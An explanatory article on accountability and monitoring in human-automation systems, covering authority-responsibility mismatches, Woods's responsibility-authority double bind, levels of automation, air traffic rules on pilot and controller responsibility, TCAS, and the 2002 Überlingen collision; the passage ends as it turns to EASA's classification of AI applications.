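# Accountability and monitoring in human-automation systems, from confirming an action to taking over

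## Who can act, who acts and who answers for the result

In a system that people and machines run together, monitoring means checking whether another agent's action is going right and deciding whether to step in. An agent is anyone or anything that can carry out an action, such as a pilot, an air traffic controller or an autopilot. Monitoring becomes especially important when one agent acts and another answers for the outcome. For decades, autopilots have been able to steer airliners for most of a flight while the captain remains answerable for where the aircraft goes.

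The subject belongs to human factors and cognitive engineering, which study how people work with machines. Early work in these fields dealt mainly with how to divide tasks between the two. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues published a list comparing the strengths of humans (improvisation, judgment) with those of machines (speed, repetition). In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank ranked automation on a scale of ten levels. David Woods pointed out in 1985 that the agent who performs a task may not be the one responsible for its outcome, and researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology later turned that observation into definitions precise enough to simulate.

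### Capability, authority and responsibility

*Analysis and Synthesis of Allocations of Authority and Responsibility* (Bhattacharyya, 2016), a master's thesis on air traffic, gives the fullest set of definitions. It starts from the concept of operation, which specifies how an operation runs, who carries out each part and under what conditions. Each part is an action performed by a single agent.

Capability is an agent's ability to perform a given action. Bhattacharyya treats it as a matter of degree, because the same agent may be better at an action in some circumstances than in others. A crew that can keep its distance from the aircraft ahead in clear air may be unable to do so in cloud because it lacks the necessary information.

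Authority is the assignment to carry out an action, and the agent that holds it is the acting agent. In ordinary speech authority means the right to give orders, but here even a simple device has authority over an action if the design assigns it that action. A sensible design assigns each agent only actions it can perform, and never more at once than it can manage. A controller who can handle any one of twenty actions may still fail when eight of them are due at the same time.

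The responsible agent is the one designated, usually by law or policy, as accountable for an action's outcome, whether or not it performs the action. *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation* (Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya, 2015) uses the term "accountability" in an organisational, regulatory and legal sense, so the responsible agent answers to an employer, a regulator or a court.

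Definitions of authority vary slightly. Johnson, in *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, a report to NASA on work from 2006 to 2010, ties authority to having the resources to perform a function. By that definition, an agent assigned a function without the means to perform it has no real authority, whereas by Bhattacharyya's it has authority but lacks capability. Bhattacharyya's definition is more convenient because it separates who is assigned a function from who can perform it.

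A small case from the thesis shows how the terms fit together. It has two agents and three actions.

| Action | Who can perform it | Acting agent | Responsible agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent 1 | Agent 1 | Agent 1 |
| 2 | Agents 1 and 2 | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
| 3 | Agent 2 | Agent 2 | Agent 2 |

In actions 1 and 3, the agent that does the work also answers for it. Action 2 has an authority-responsibility mismatch because agent 1 performs it but agent 2 bears the legal consequences. Agent 2 therefore has to monitor agent 1. A designer could remove the mismatch by having agent 2 perform the action or by making agent 1 accountable for it. The designer may also want to keep the mismatch as a deliberate second check.

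The capability column shows that agent 2 can perform action 2, so it could take over the action if agent 1 failed. Without that ability, agent 2 would still answer for the outcome, but it could only watch, object or call for help.

### Accountability, cause, liability and blame

In everyday English, "responsible" means several things that do not always go together in practice. Johnson recounts an accident that shows the difference. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 flew into mountainous terrain near Cali, Colombia. The chart and the database in the flight management system (the computer that holds the route) used the same single character for two different waypoints (the points that define a route). The controller sent the crew direct to one waypoint, but the crew selected the other, and the aircraft followed the wrong path.

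The causes of that outcome include an ambiguous label, a mistaken selection and a computer that steered exactly as programmed. None of these changed who was accountable for keeping the aircraft clear of terrain. The pilots were accountable before anyone touched the computer, and they remained accountable while it navigated.

Legal liability, the obligation to pay compensation or bear a penalty, is narrower than accountability. It can fall on a company that had nobody in the cockpit. A pilot may have to explain an outcome to an employer or a regulator even if no court finds the pilot liable. Blame is a judgment of fault, and people can answer for an outcome without deserving blame. Johnson's account of Cali allows for this distinction. It says the pilots abrogated their responsibility, and it offers competing tasks or false trust in the automation as the reason. The same report objects that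 observers label misplaced trust "human error" even when the division of work gave the human no sound basis for judging the machine.

Of these notions, accountability bears most directly on monitoring, because somebody assigns it in advance. Investigators establish causes, and courts and colleagues assign liability and blame, after the outcome is known. A person who knows beforehand that they will have to explain an outcome has a reason to watch it develop.

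The designation can also be abused. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that adding a human to automated decision-making about individuals should not become a way to deflect accountability for what the system decides.

### Dividing the work creates more of it

Function allocation is the design decision about which agent, human or machine, does which action. A common approach is to automate whatever the technology permits and leave the rest to people. Bhattacharyya calls this leftover allocation, following earlier writers, and notes that the work left to people usually includes a good deal of monitoring.

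A machine can take over authority much more easily than accountability. Johnson observes that automation has no sense of responsibility and does not worry about consequences. A person who delegates a job to it remains ultimately answerable. Every action that passes from a human to a machine therefore creates a new mismatch between authority and accountability, unless the law or the operator's policy moves accountability elsewhere, for instance to a manufacturer.

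The literature distinguishes taskwork from teamwork. Taskwork is what the goal requires regardless of who does it. For example, an aircraft has to slow down before landing, whether a pilot or a computer sets the thrust. Teamwork is the additional work that arises from splitting the job between agents. *Modeling human-automation function allocation*, a journal article on teams of humans and automated agents, states that allocating the taskwork creates the need for teamwork functions to coordinate it.

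Johnson uses airspeed as an example. A pilot who controls speed by hand reads the airspeed and corrects it, in the model every two seconds. This is one action on one quantity. When the automation holds the speed, it makes the same correction fifty times a second, and the pilot no longer has to correct it by hand. But this adds a second quantity, the target speed, and a second action, in which the pilot updates the target about once a minute or whenever the controller issues an instruction. Flight itself requires neither. They exist because two agents now share the job, and information must be transferred each time one agent needs a value the other has set.

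Monitoring is teamwork in the same sense. When Johnson's model assigns the automation to manage the aircraft's progress along its waypoints, it also schedules an action for the pilot to monitor that progress. A designer who counts only the actions the automation has taken over will underestimate what the pilot still has to do.

### An aircraft that must keep its distance

An airliner begins its arrival at the top of descent, a point that the flight management system calculates. In an optimal profile descent, the aircraft then descends along a continuous path, with the engines near idle for much of the way, instead of levelling off at a series of assigned altitudes. This saves fuel but depends on timing. If the controller orders the descent early, the aircraft may have to come down in steps, or more slowly and at a shallower angle. If the order comes late, the crew may need the speed brakes,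 panels that add drag, to get back to the planned path.

Other traffic complicates the plan because every aircraft trails a wake of disturbed air, so the next one must reach the runway a safe interval behind. In interval management, an aircraft adjusts its speed to stay a set interval behind a named lead aircraft. Ijtsma and colleagues model this procedure for arrivals at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport, where two aircraft approach from the east, the second sixty seconds behind the first, and a third joins from the west. The two aircraft from the east are enough to show who does what.

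The controller decides the landing order, names the lead aircraft and clears the follower to descend and, later, to make its final approach. A spacing tool, in this example in the follower's cockpit, uses the lead aircraft's position and speed to calculate the airspeed that will hold the interval. In Bhattacharyya's model, the tool repeats this calculation whenever the required speed is due to change by more than one knot. The crew enters the speed into the autoflight system, sets the flaps and speed brakes and lowers the landing gear. The autopilot then moves the control surfaces, and the autothrottle sets the engine thrust.

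So far the example covers only authority. Suppose that policy makes the crew accountable for flying the correct speed and the controller accountable for the interval between the two aircraft. There are now two mismatches between who acts and who is accountable, one nested inside the other. The autoflight system controls the speed but the crew is accountable for it, so the crew has to monitor the airspeed. The crew and its tool maintain the interval but the controller is accountable for it, so the controller has to monitor the interval. If a new policy made the crew accountable for the interval as well, the controller would lose a monitoring duty and the crew would gain one, although every agent would still perform the same actions. Actual air traffic rules divide accountability in more detail.

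### What a level of automation leaves out

Designers often describe such arrangements by their level of automation. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, which Johnson reprints, the human at level 1 does the whole job up to handing it to the computer to implement. At level 5 the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves. At level 6 it selects an action and tells the human in plenty of time to stop it. At level 8 it does the whole job and reports what it did only if the human asks. At level 10 it decides whether to do the job and whether to tell the human.

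The levels on the scale describe who selects an action, who executes it and who is told about it, but not who answers for the result. For an autothrottle at level 8, one policy could make the captain accountable for the airspeed and another could make the manufacturer accountable. The level would be the same, but only the first policy would oblige the captain, as the accountable party, to watch the speed.

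The scale is still useful for planning because it specifies what information reaches the human and when. Someone who answers for a level 6 action can count on a warning, while someone who answers for a level 8 action has to seek out the information. But the scale is a poor guide even to who controls the outcome. Bhattacharyya describes operators who consistently overrode their automation, and others who unthinkingly carried out what were nominally only a machine's suggestions. There is dissatisfaction with such schemes outside aviation too. *Function Allocation* (2025), a literature review for the nuclear industry, aims to give designers more than "mere descriptions of the roles" of humans and automation.

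"Human in the loop", the usual phrase in debates about automated decisions, is similarly broad. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) finds that it can mean trivial monitoring, a single action at the end of the process, involved interaction, or anything in between. It also finds that European data protection and AI law covers such set-ups only in part and does not account for their variety. "Supervisor" is just as broad. In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, an article on automated road vehicles, the supervisor both notices that something needs correcting and intervenes to correct it.

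Those are different demands, and a person may be able to meet one and not the other. Strictly, monitoring ends where the responsible agent starts to change what is happening, but the duty to monitor includes being ready to do so. From the lightest demand to the heaviest, the degrees are:

- **Confirmation:** checking that the action took place or that its result looks right, as when the crew reads the new target speed on its display.
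- **Process monitoring:** also following the inputs, calculations and progress, as when the crew checks that the spacing tool is tracking the correct lead aircraft.
- **Intervention:** changing what the acting agent is doing, as when the controller tells the crew to slow down.
- **Takeover:** assuming all authority for the function and performing it, as when the controller cancels interval management and assigns every speed directly.

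## Why answering for an outcome creates a duty to monitor

The degrees of monitoring describe how much a responsible agent may have to do, but not why it has to do anything. The usual explanation is an argument from accountability. For the crew and the autothrottle in the spacing example, it runs as follows:

1. The crew is accountable for the aircraft's airspeed.
2. The autothrottle produces that airspeed.
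3. The autothrottle can fail to hold the right speed, at a time nobody knows in advance.
4. The crew can prevent harm, but only by noticing the problem and acting in time.
5. The crew therefore has to keep watch on the airspeed.

The conclusion sounds obvious, but it needs all four premises, and each of them can be false in a real system.

### What the premises require

This argument for monitoring holds only if the crew is accountable for the outcome itself. If policy made the crew answerable only for entering the speed correctly, then under this argument it would have no duty to watch the speed after checking the entry. In practice, people usually remain accountable for what their automation does. Johnson allows an exception only for automation proven safe in all foreseeable operating conditions.

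Answering for an outcome creates a duty to monitor only when another agent is doing the work. A pilot who controls speed by hand has to read the airspeed anyway, which is why Johnson sees no need for separate monitoring when the responsible agent is also the one acting. Once the autothrottle takes over, controlling the speed no longer depends on the pilot reading the airspeed, so checking it becomes a separate task that the pilot has to remember.

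Failure can occur even when no equipment is broken. Johnson describes arrivals in which an unexpected tailwind or a late descent instruction makes the target altitude and speed unreachable. The autoflight system works as designed, yet the outcome the crew answers for is going wrong. The crew's immediate job is to get the aircraft back to a stable state, often by disconnecting the automation and flying by hand, and it can look for the cause later. The crew also has to keep monitoring because it doesn't know when a failure will occur; if it knew when the autothrottle would fail, one check at that moment would be enough.

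The remaining premise combines two abilities, since monitoring can prevent a bad outcome only if the person can both notice a problem and act on it. Noticing depends partly on what the displays show. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) uses aviation examples in which the interface did not convey to the flight crew what the autoflight system was doing. The examples include automation that worked as designed but still contributed to a safety event. Even an attentive crew may miss the problem in that situation. Acting requires a control and enough time to use it.

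Even when every premise holds, the duty to keep watch only requires the crew to look often enough to correct in time any problem that began just after the last look. If an error takes ten minutes to become dangerous and one minute to correct, a glance every few minutes is enough, but an error that becomes dangerous in seconds requires almost continuous attention.

### Woods's computer consultant

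Woods, in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), examined what happens when a machine proposes a solution and a person has to answer for it. He worked at the Westinghouse research centre in Pittsburgh when companies were under pressure to turn expert systems into products. These programs were meant to reproduce a specialist's judgment, for example in medical diagnosis.

His example is a hypothetical computer consultant. The user starts a session, and the program controls which data the user gathers. The program then offers a solution, sometimes with a justification, and the user either acts on the solution or overrides it. The designers call the program a success if its solutions are usually correct. They have concentrated on making the program an expert and left the user to collect its data and filter out its poor solutions.

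The user is responsible for the outcome and in principle has the authority to override the program. Woods doubted that this authority was real in practice, because the user can do little except accept or reject what the program produces. He called the result a responsibility-authority double bind. Some users will reject everything, perhaps by finding or inventing reasons to call the machine unreliable. Others will never override it, because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them, and so they stop exercising a responsibility they still formally hold. Woods cited earlier reports of the same bind, including a 1976 evaluation of an automated steel mill.

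People who refer a problem to a human specialist usually hand over authority and responsibility together, so the specialist becomes the main problem solver. The user of a computer consultant hands over most of the problem solving but keeps all of the responsibility.

Filtering is also difficult in itself. Woods treated it as a problem in signal detection, the theory of how observers distinguish a signal from noise. Two quantities describe the user's performance. Sensitivity is the ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The response criterion is how much evidence the user needs before accepting or rejecting a solution, given the consequences of each kind of mistake.

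Suppose the program produces 100 solutions and 90 are correct. A user who accepts them all lets 10 errors through, and a user who rejects them all discards 90 correct solutions. These are the two sides of the double bind. Both users have set their criterion to an extreme, and neither is telling good solutions from bad. Making users accountable may shift their criterion, but it does not give them the expertise or information that their sensitivity depends on.

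Woods wrote that very little was known about how well people filter another decision maker's solutions. He also saw reason to expect their expertise to decline, because people learn by doing and the machine now does the work. The program's explanations might help, but he had met developers who were reluctant to provide them. Some feared that a series of explanations would help competitors copy the program, and others feared that staff who learned too much from it would leave and compete with the company.

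Taking over can be as hard as noticing an error. Woods quotes a description of an engineer whose design program lays out an integrated circuit and stops with five wires unconnected. The engineer is supposed to finish the job but does not know why the program put the other parts where it did, so he has to rethink the problem from the beginning. He knows that something is wrong and has permission to intervene, but he does not understand enough of the work already done.

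A user can check each of the computer consultant's solutions before accepting it, and nothing happens until then. An autopilot moves the aircraft without waiting for approval, so its supervisor cannot rely on a single check beforehand and has to catch errors while they are already having an effect.

### From the consultant to the flight deck

Later writers extended the idea from advice to automated action and used "double bind" more broadly. Feigh and Pritchett (2014), in *Requirements for effective function allocation*, use it for the general situation in which people remain responsible for what automation does, which is an authority-responsibility mismatch. Woods's original double bind is narrower and worse, because the user also has no good way of dealing with the mismatch. A captain who understands the autopilot, can see what it is doing and can disconnect it has a mismatch but is not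 in Woods's double bind.

Johnson turned the link between mismatch and monitoring into a rule for analysing designs. According to his report, mismatches "induce monitoring functions to supervise delegated functions". An analyst can therefore check a proposed division of work for each function that one agent performs and another answers for, and add any monitoring the designer left out.

In one of the report's designs, a highly automated arrival that was not yet in service, controllers would send instructions by data link straight into the flight management system. The design explicitly gives the pilot two jobs, managing the aircraft's configuration and carrying out operating procedures. It also depends on the pilot to verify the state of the aircraft, judge whether the automation can meet the air traffic restrictions, and check that it is using the right data, such as the correct arrival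 route. These implicit duties follow from the pilot's continuing responsibility for detecting anything abnormal.

Feigh and Pritchett set five requirements for any such division of work. Each agent must be able to perform each of its functions, and all of them together. The teamwork that the division creates must be reasonable. The division must suit the way the work unfolds over time, and it should result from deliberate design decisions rather than from whatever the technology permits.

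Monitoring, like any other function, must be something a person can do, both on its own and alongside their other tasks. A design that relies on a pilot to check a calculation fails the first requirement if the pilot cannot judge whether the calculation is correct. It fails the second if the pilot could check it but has to do four other things at the same moment. Feigh and Pritchett warn that competing activities or natural complacency may keep people from monitoring as diligently as a design implicitly requires. They add that designers commonly judge machines by a lower standard than human colleagues, asking only whether the machine can execute the function in expected conditions. For a person, designers would also ask who takes responsibility for the result.

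Legal responsibility makes the duty to monitor more demanding. A person who is legally responsible for what a machine does has to follow its work in enough detail, and check it often enough, to step in as fast as the machine can fail. More capable automation does not remove this duty as long as that person remains legally responsible.

A designer who imposes a duty to monitor therefore needs to determine whether the person could recognise a failure from the information available at the time and their knowledge of how the automation uses it, and whether they could still recover the situation after a reasonable reaction time. If the person could not do both, the argument from accountability fails, because it assumes that they can notice the failure and act on it. The law may still hold the person responsible, but closer monitoring will not prevent the harm.

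### Two systems that pilots check only before flight

Two systems on modern airliners show where the duty to monitor ends. With fly-by-wire, the pilot moves a yoke or sidestick, and a flight control computer interprets the movement as the motion the pilot wants from the aircraft and calculates the commands for the control surfaces. The full authority digital engine controller starts and manages an engine, work that once helped to justify a third member of the flight crew. With the controller, a crew of two starts each engine with a simple switch.

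In flight, the pilot cannot take over either computer's work. The pilot can intervene only before takeoff, by deciding not to fly if something looks wrong during the start-up checks. The duty to monitor these functions is therefore limited to a check before flight. Requiring a pilot to follow the flight control computer's calculations over the Atlantic would make no sense, because the pilot could not act on what he or she found.

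An autopilot can fly for hours without help, but the pilot still has to monitor it and intervene when in doubt, because the pilot can disconnect it and take the controls. The same goes for a driver using Tesla's Autopilot. Fly-by-wire and the engine controller also work unaided, but the responsible person has no such duty to monitor them because they cannot change the outcome by stepping in.

A designer could relieve the pilot of the duty to monitor by removing the means to intervene, but the danger would remain. Fly-by-wire and engine controllers are acceptable because certifiers examine with particular care whether they can function independently. Much of the work of finding faults moves from the pilot in flight to the engineers and regulators who assess the system before it enters service. This is close to Johnson's exception for automation proven safe in all foreseeable conditions.

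Another reading of the two cases is that the pilot is no longer responsible for these functions at all. The argument would then fail at its first premise, accountability, rather than at the premise about acting in time, but the result for monitoring would be the same.

The exception is also narrow, covering only the computers' internal work. Pilots still have a duty to monitor the flight wherever they can act. They watch the aircraft's movement and the engines' output, and they can shut down a failing engine and land with the other.

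### Accountability that only looks back

A critic could reply that accountability concerns the past. Someone asks for an explanation or imposes a penalty after the outcome, so it is unclear how accountability could create a duty to monitor beforehand.

In Arizona in 2018, a self-driving Uber vehicle hit and killed a pedestrian whom its automated system had failed to classify correctly. The safety driver, whose job was to monitor the system, had been streaming a television programme. According to JOLT Digest, an online law publication at Harvard, Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, while the driver faced a charge of negligent homicide.

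The driver was charged after the death for what they had done before it. Negligence means failing to take the care one owed at the time, so the charge, fair or not, presupposed that the driver already had a duty to watch the road.

Liability to pay compensation does not by itself create a duty to monitor. The prospect of paying gives a company a reason to build a better system, but it does not oblige anyone to watch the road. That duty arises when an employer or regulator has made someone accountable for an outcome in advance and put that person in a position to prevent it.

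### A delegate that seldom fails

People do not monitor everyone they delegate work to. A manager who trusts an experienced colleague may not check a project until it is finished, and it can seem unreasonable to trust a reliable machine less.

Woods's remark about specialists partly explains the duty to monitor. We can leave a specialist alone partly because the specialist has accepted responsibility along with the work. A machine cannot accept responsibility, even if it has a good record. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues write in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013) that only people are held responsible for consequences.

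A machine's reliability also depends on the situation in which it is used. Bradshaw and colleagues give the example of a household thermostat, which does its limited job very well without supervision but was never meant to work as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. A long record of success indoors is weak evidence of how it would perform there, just as a thousand smooth arrivals in ordinary winds are weak evidence about an arrival with an unusual tailwind. Somebody therefore has to notice when conditions move outside those the record covers.

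Too much supervision also causes problems. Bradshaw and colleagues distinguish a machine's self-sufficiency, its ability to manage without help, from its self-directedness, the freedom that people allow it. Giving a machine more freedom than its abilities justify is over-trust. Giving it less is under-reliance, which they illustrate with the early Mars rovers. NASA did not fully trust the rovers' advanced capabilities, and the consequences of failure were serious, so a sizeable team of engineers micromanaged the rovers.

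The objection is right that a good record in the same conditions justifies lighter monitoring, and lighter still if the machine also gives early warning of trouble. Managers find some subordinates easy to supervise because they report what they are doing and ask for help before a problem becomes a crisis. Much automation gives no warning until it is already in difficulty. Bradshaw and colleagues borrow Woods's phrase "strong silent automation" for machines that do not give people the signals they need to anticipate what comes next. A reliable machine of this sort may need closer watching than a slightly less reliable one that signals when it is uncertain.

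### A mismatch kept on purpose

So far, this section has treated monitoring as extra work that results from dividing a task between agents. Sometimes, however, a designer wants a second agent to check an action, and so makes that agent accountable for it even though the first agent performs it. The argument still applies, because the designer is relying on accountability to make the second agent monitor the first.

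The flight deck has a related safeguard. Today's autoflight systems can manage nearly every aspect of the trajectory, but the pilot has to enter each altitude the controller clears. The setting on the mode control panel is a visible reminder and a limit below which the automation will not descend. Johnson describes this as a deliberate way of ensuring safety. The automation still flies the descent and the pilot still answers for it, but a person has entered the altitude that keeps the aircraft at a safe height. In the data-link design, the automation would update the target altitude itself, which would save the pilot a step but remove that check.

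A second check catches fewer errors when both agents tend to make the same mistakes. If the acting agent makes an error in one action out of 100, and the monitor misses one error out of 100 for unrelated reasons, only one action in 10,000 goes wrong unnoticed. But if both agents rely on the same faulty sensor, the monitor will miss nearly all the errors that the sensor causes, and the rate of unnoticed errors could stay close to one in 100.

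Woods also distinguished redundant from diverse arrangements. In a redundant arrangement, the user solves the whole problem again and compares answers with the machine, while in a diverse one, the person and the machine contribute different knowledge. Woods left open which is more reliable in general, though he thought redundancy might help with problems such as human inconsistency or memory lapses. He cited analyses of an automated monitor followed by a human decision maker. The pair could perform much better or much worse than the machine alone, depending mainly on how readily the machine raised an alarm and on the person's workload and monitoring strategy.

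Deliberate checks also make agents wait for one another. A crew ready for take-off cannot go until the controller has checked the situation and cleared the crew. The timing of a check also matters. Confirming a small electric aircraft's charge while it is still plugged in means guessing how much it will hold at departure, but waiting until the last moment may delay the flight. The energy the flight will need depends on the battery's condition and temperature, the payload and the wind, so a monitor who knows only the charge level will miss some real shortages and raise some false alarms.

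## How air traffic rules assign accountability and move it

Air traffic rules divide accountability by function. The pilot in command, who is in charge of the flight, answers for the aircraft. The controller answers for separation, the minimum distance between aircraft. A crew waiting for take-off clearance, for example, relies on the controller to keep other traffic away, but the pilot in command answers for the aircraft both before and after the clearance comes. The organisation that employs the controller answers for running a service in which the controller can achieve separation. Part of the controller's accountability can move to a crew in flight.

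In these rules, "responsible" means accountable, and "final authority" means the right to make the final decision about the aircraft. A captain keeps that authority even while the autopilot is flying.

### The pilot in command

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, publishes the rules of the air in Annex 2 to its founding convention. Under these rules, a pilot in command whose aircraft has right of way is still responsible for taking whatever action will best avert a collision. The German accident bureau (BFU) reproduces this clause, along with the other ICAO rules in force in 2002, in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), its report on a collision over Überlingen.

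In the United States, section 91.3 of the federal aviation regulations (eCFR, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*) makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the operation of the aircraft and the final authority over it. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break the operating rules as far as the emergency requires. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can then demand a written report explaining the deviation.

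Under the European rules, the pilot in command remains responsible when a copilot or an autopilot is flying. UK CAA's *SERA.2010 Responsibilities*, the British copy of the European text, makes the pilot in command responsible "whether manipulating the controls or not". A neighbouring article of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 923/2012* (2012) gives the pilot final authority over the aircraft while in command.

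For specialised operations such as aerial survey, this accountability lasts from when the aeroplane is first ready to move for a flight until it comes to rest afterwards, under the UK CAA's *GM1 SPO.GEN.107 Pilot-in-command responsibilities and authority*.

### The controller and the service provider

Controllers prevent collisions by keeping aircraft a prescribed distance apart, vertically or horizontally. Many airliners also carry a collision-avoidance system, but ICAO's procedures forbid controllers to rely on it. Controllers must give an aircraft with the system the same separation as one without it.

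Annex 11 applies the same principle to the service as a whole. Authorities may not consider collision-avoidance equipment when they decide whether an area needs air traffic services. The equipment is there for when separation fails, and neither controllers nor their employers may do less because it exists.

The provider must supply trained controllers, working equipment and enough staff. In 2001 the Swiss air navigation company adopted a safety policy that made each employee responsible for their own actions and managers responsible for the safety performance of their divisions. Similarly, the US Code of Federal Regulations (2014) makes the airline responsible for operational control and the captain responsible for the safety of the people, cargo and aeroplane during the flight. The organisation and the individual are thus both accountable.

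### A crew agrees to keep its own distance

The simplest transfer of accountability in flight takes a few words on the radio. In visual separation, a pilot who can see another aircraft agrees to stay clear of it. In a visual approach, a crew on an instrument flight plan flies to the runway by eye instead of following an instrument procedure. Crews often do both on busy arrivals in good weather.

Suppose one airliner is following another towards the runway. At first the controller is accountable for the spacing between them and has to monitor it, as in the earlier spacing example. The controller then points out the leading aircraft, and the crew behind reports seeing it. Under ICAO and US procedures, the controller can now clear that crew for a visual approach and tell it to maintain its own separation, though the crew can decline.

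If the crew agrees to keep its own spacing from the aircraft ahead, it both controls the interval and is accountable for it, including the distance needed to avoid that aircraft's wake. Control and accountability for that pair of aircraft are then no longer split between crew and controller. The crew must keep the aircraft ahead in sight and tell the controller immediately if it loses sight of it.

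The controller has less to monitor but must still separate both aircraft from other arrivals and departures, and may need to warn the crew about wake turbulence. If the crew reports losing sight of the leader, the controller has to establish another form of separation and is again accountable for the interval. Otherwise the arrangement lasts until the two flight paths diverge or the leader is out of the way, usually because it has landed.

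A visual approach does not always transfer responsibility for spacing from the controller to the crew. In the United States, a controller may clear a crew for a visual approach when they can see the runway but not the aircraft ahead, and the controller then remains responsible for the spacing between the two aircraft.

The procedure has two safeguards. The crew confirms that it can see the other aircraft before it accepts accountability, and the crew and the controller both hear when accountability moves. The procedure can still fail if the crew is looking at the wrong aircraft, and the controller may not be able to detect this mistake from the radio exchange.

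### TCAS issues a resolution advisory

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) can cause a transfer of accountability without any conversation. A computer in each aircraft queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates the time until their closest approach. Above about 20,000 feet, it can issue a traffic advisory 48 seconds before closest approach and a resolution advisory 35 seconds before.

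A traffic advisory prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft, but the crew must not manoeuvre on that basis alone. In a resolution advisory, TCAS selects a vertical manoeuvre for the pilots to fly, such as a climb or descent at 1,500 feet per minute, and pilots train to begin it within five seconds. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers coordinate so that one crew receives an advisory to climb and the other to descend.

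The controller is normally responsible for separation between aircraft, and each pilot in command for their own aircraft. Under the ICAO procedures of 2002, once an aircraft leaves its clearance to comply with a collision-avoidance advisory, the controller is no longer responsible for separating it from any aircraft that its manoeuvre directly affects. The controller remains responsible for separating all other aircraft.

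The crew must report the manoeuvre as soon as it can. After the report, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path but should pass on information about other traffic where possible. The controller keeps monitoring, but only to inform the crew. Under FAA guidance from 2001, the second pilot was to check that the aircraft was reaching the required vertical speed and help search for the other aircraft. A crew that did not respond to the advisory effectively took responsibility for the safety of the outcome.

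When TCAS announces that the conflict is over, the crew returns to its clearance and reports this. The controller becomes responsible for separation again when they acknowledge that the aircraft has returned. If the aircraft is still returning, the controller can instead issue a new clearance and becomes responsible again once the crew acknowledges it.

The controller therefore stops being accountable when the aircraft departs from its clearance, and may not know it, because some time may pass before the crew has a chance to speak. The controller becomes accountable again only through an exchange that both sides hear.

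### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft was flying north from Italy and a Tupolev 154 was flying west from Moscow to Barcelona. Both were at 36,000 feet over southern Germany, under the control of the centre in Zurich. They collided near Überlingen, and all 71 people on the two aircraft died. BFU reconstructed the last two minutes from flight recorders, radar and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer.

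| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 128 | A conflict alarm goes off at the neighbouring control centre in Karlsruhe |
| 50 | TCAS issues traffic advisories in both aircraft |
| 43 | The Zurich controller starts telling the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS issues an advisory to climb in the Tupolev and one to descend in the Boeing |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction, and the Tupolev crew acknowledges it |
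| 13 | The Boeing crew reports its TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear it |
| 8 | TCAS issues an advisory in the Tupolev to increase the climb |

Both aircraft began to descend about 35 seconds before the collision, the Boeing following TCAS and the Tupolev following the controller's instruction. They descended at similar rates, and eight seconds before impact their altitudes differed by less than 100 feet.

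In the Tupolev, the copilot pointed out that TCAS was indicating a climb. The pilot in command, an instructor in the right-hand seat, answered that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot was sitting behind the other pilots and had no official function on the flight. The airline's documents listed the captain in the left-hand seat as pilot in command, while the Russian ministry's listed the instructor, and the investigators decided it was the instructor.

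The rules gave the crew mixed guidance. An attachment to ICAO's Annex 10 warned pilots against any manoeuvre opposite to a resolution advisory. Another ICAO document still let pilots use their best judgement and full authority to resolve a conflict. The Tupolev's operations manual treated visual lookout and following the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding a collision, with TCAS as an additional instrument. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control but also required pilots to follow an advisory that contradicted their clearance. BFU listed these incomplete and partly contradictory regulations among the systemic causes.

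*Case study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (Albright, 2012) describes an earlier example of this conflict. In January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft carrying 677 people nearly collided after a trainee controller gave one crew an instruction that conflicted with TCAS.

TCAS coordinates the manoeuvres of two aircraft, which weakens the defence that the Tupolev commander's final authority let him choose between two sources of advice. The Boeing crew's descent was safe only if the Tupolev did not also descend, and they could not know what the other commander would choose. In the analysis that FlightGlobal quotes, the investigators concluded that the design allows only one procedure after a resolution advisory, which is to follow it. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, held that advisories come before everything except fundamentals such as avoiding terrain, according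 to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. The European rules of the air now require crews to follow an advisory even against a controller's instruction.

Who was responsible for separation in the last half minute is harder to establish. The Boeing left its clearance to comply with TCAS about 35 seconds before the collision. On a literal reading of the ICAO procedure, the controller was then no longer responsible for separating it from any aircraft its descent affected, which plausibly included the Tupolev. But he did not know this, and six seconds later he repeated the instruction to descend. Controllers were forbidden to interfere with a TCAS manoeuvre only after a pilot had reported it, and he never heard the report. The TCAS equipment had a function for sending advisories to the ground automatically, but it was not yet in use.

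Even under the literal reading, a later transfer of accountability does not excuse the controller's earlier failure to monitor. BFU identified two immediate causes. Air traffic control noticed the conflict too late, so its first instruction to descend came when the prescribed separation could no longer be achieved, and the Tupolev crew continued its descent against the advisory.

The controller was working alone that night while a colleague rested. BFU found that the company's management had tolerated this practice for years and had not ensured that all open workstations were continuously staffed. These failures by the service provider affected how well the controller could monitor. BFU investigated to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame or liability, so its list of causes does not establish each party's legal duties.

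The Karlsruhe controllers saw the danger more than two minutes before the collision and tried eleven times to telephone Zurich. They could in theory have broadcast a warning on the international emergency frequency, but they lacked the authority to intervene on their own, and their regulations required them to coordinate first with the responsible controller, whom they could not reach. Zurich was accountable and had the authority to intervene, but did not notice the danger in time.

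### Systems that decide for themselves

TCAS selects a manoeuvre and a pilot flies it, but regulators are now preparing for systems that do both. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies artificial intelligence applications by the role left to the human. Its March 2024 concept paper distinguished three levels, each divided in two. Later EASA material adds a level 0 for systems that gather and analyse information but neither deal directly with the end user nor feed into a decision.

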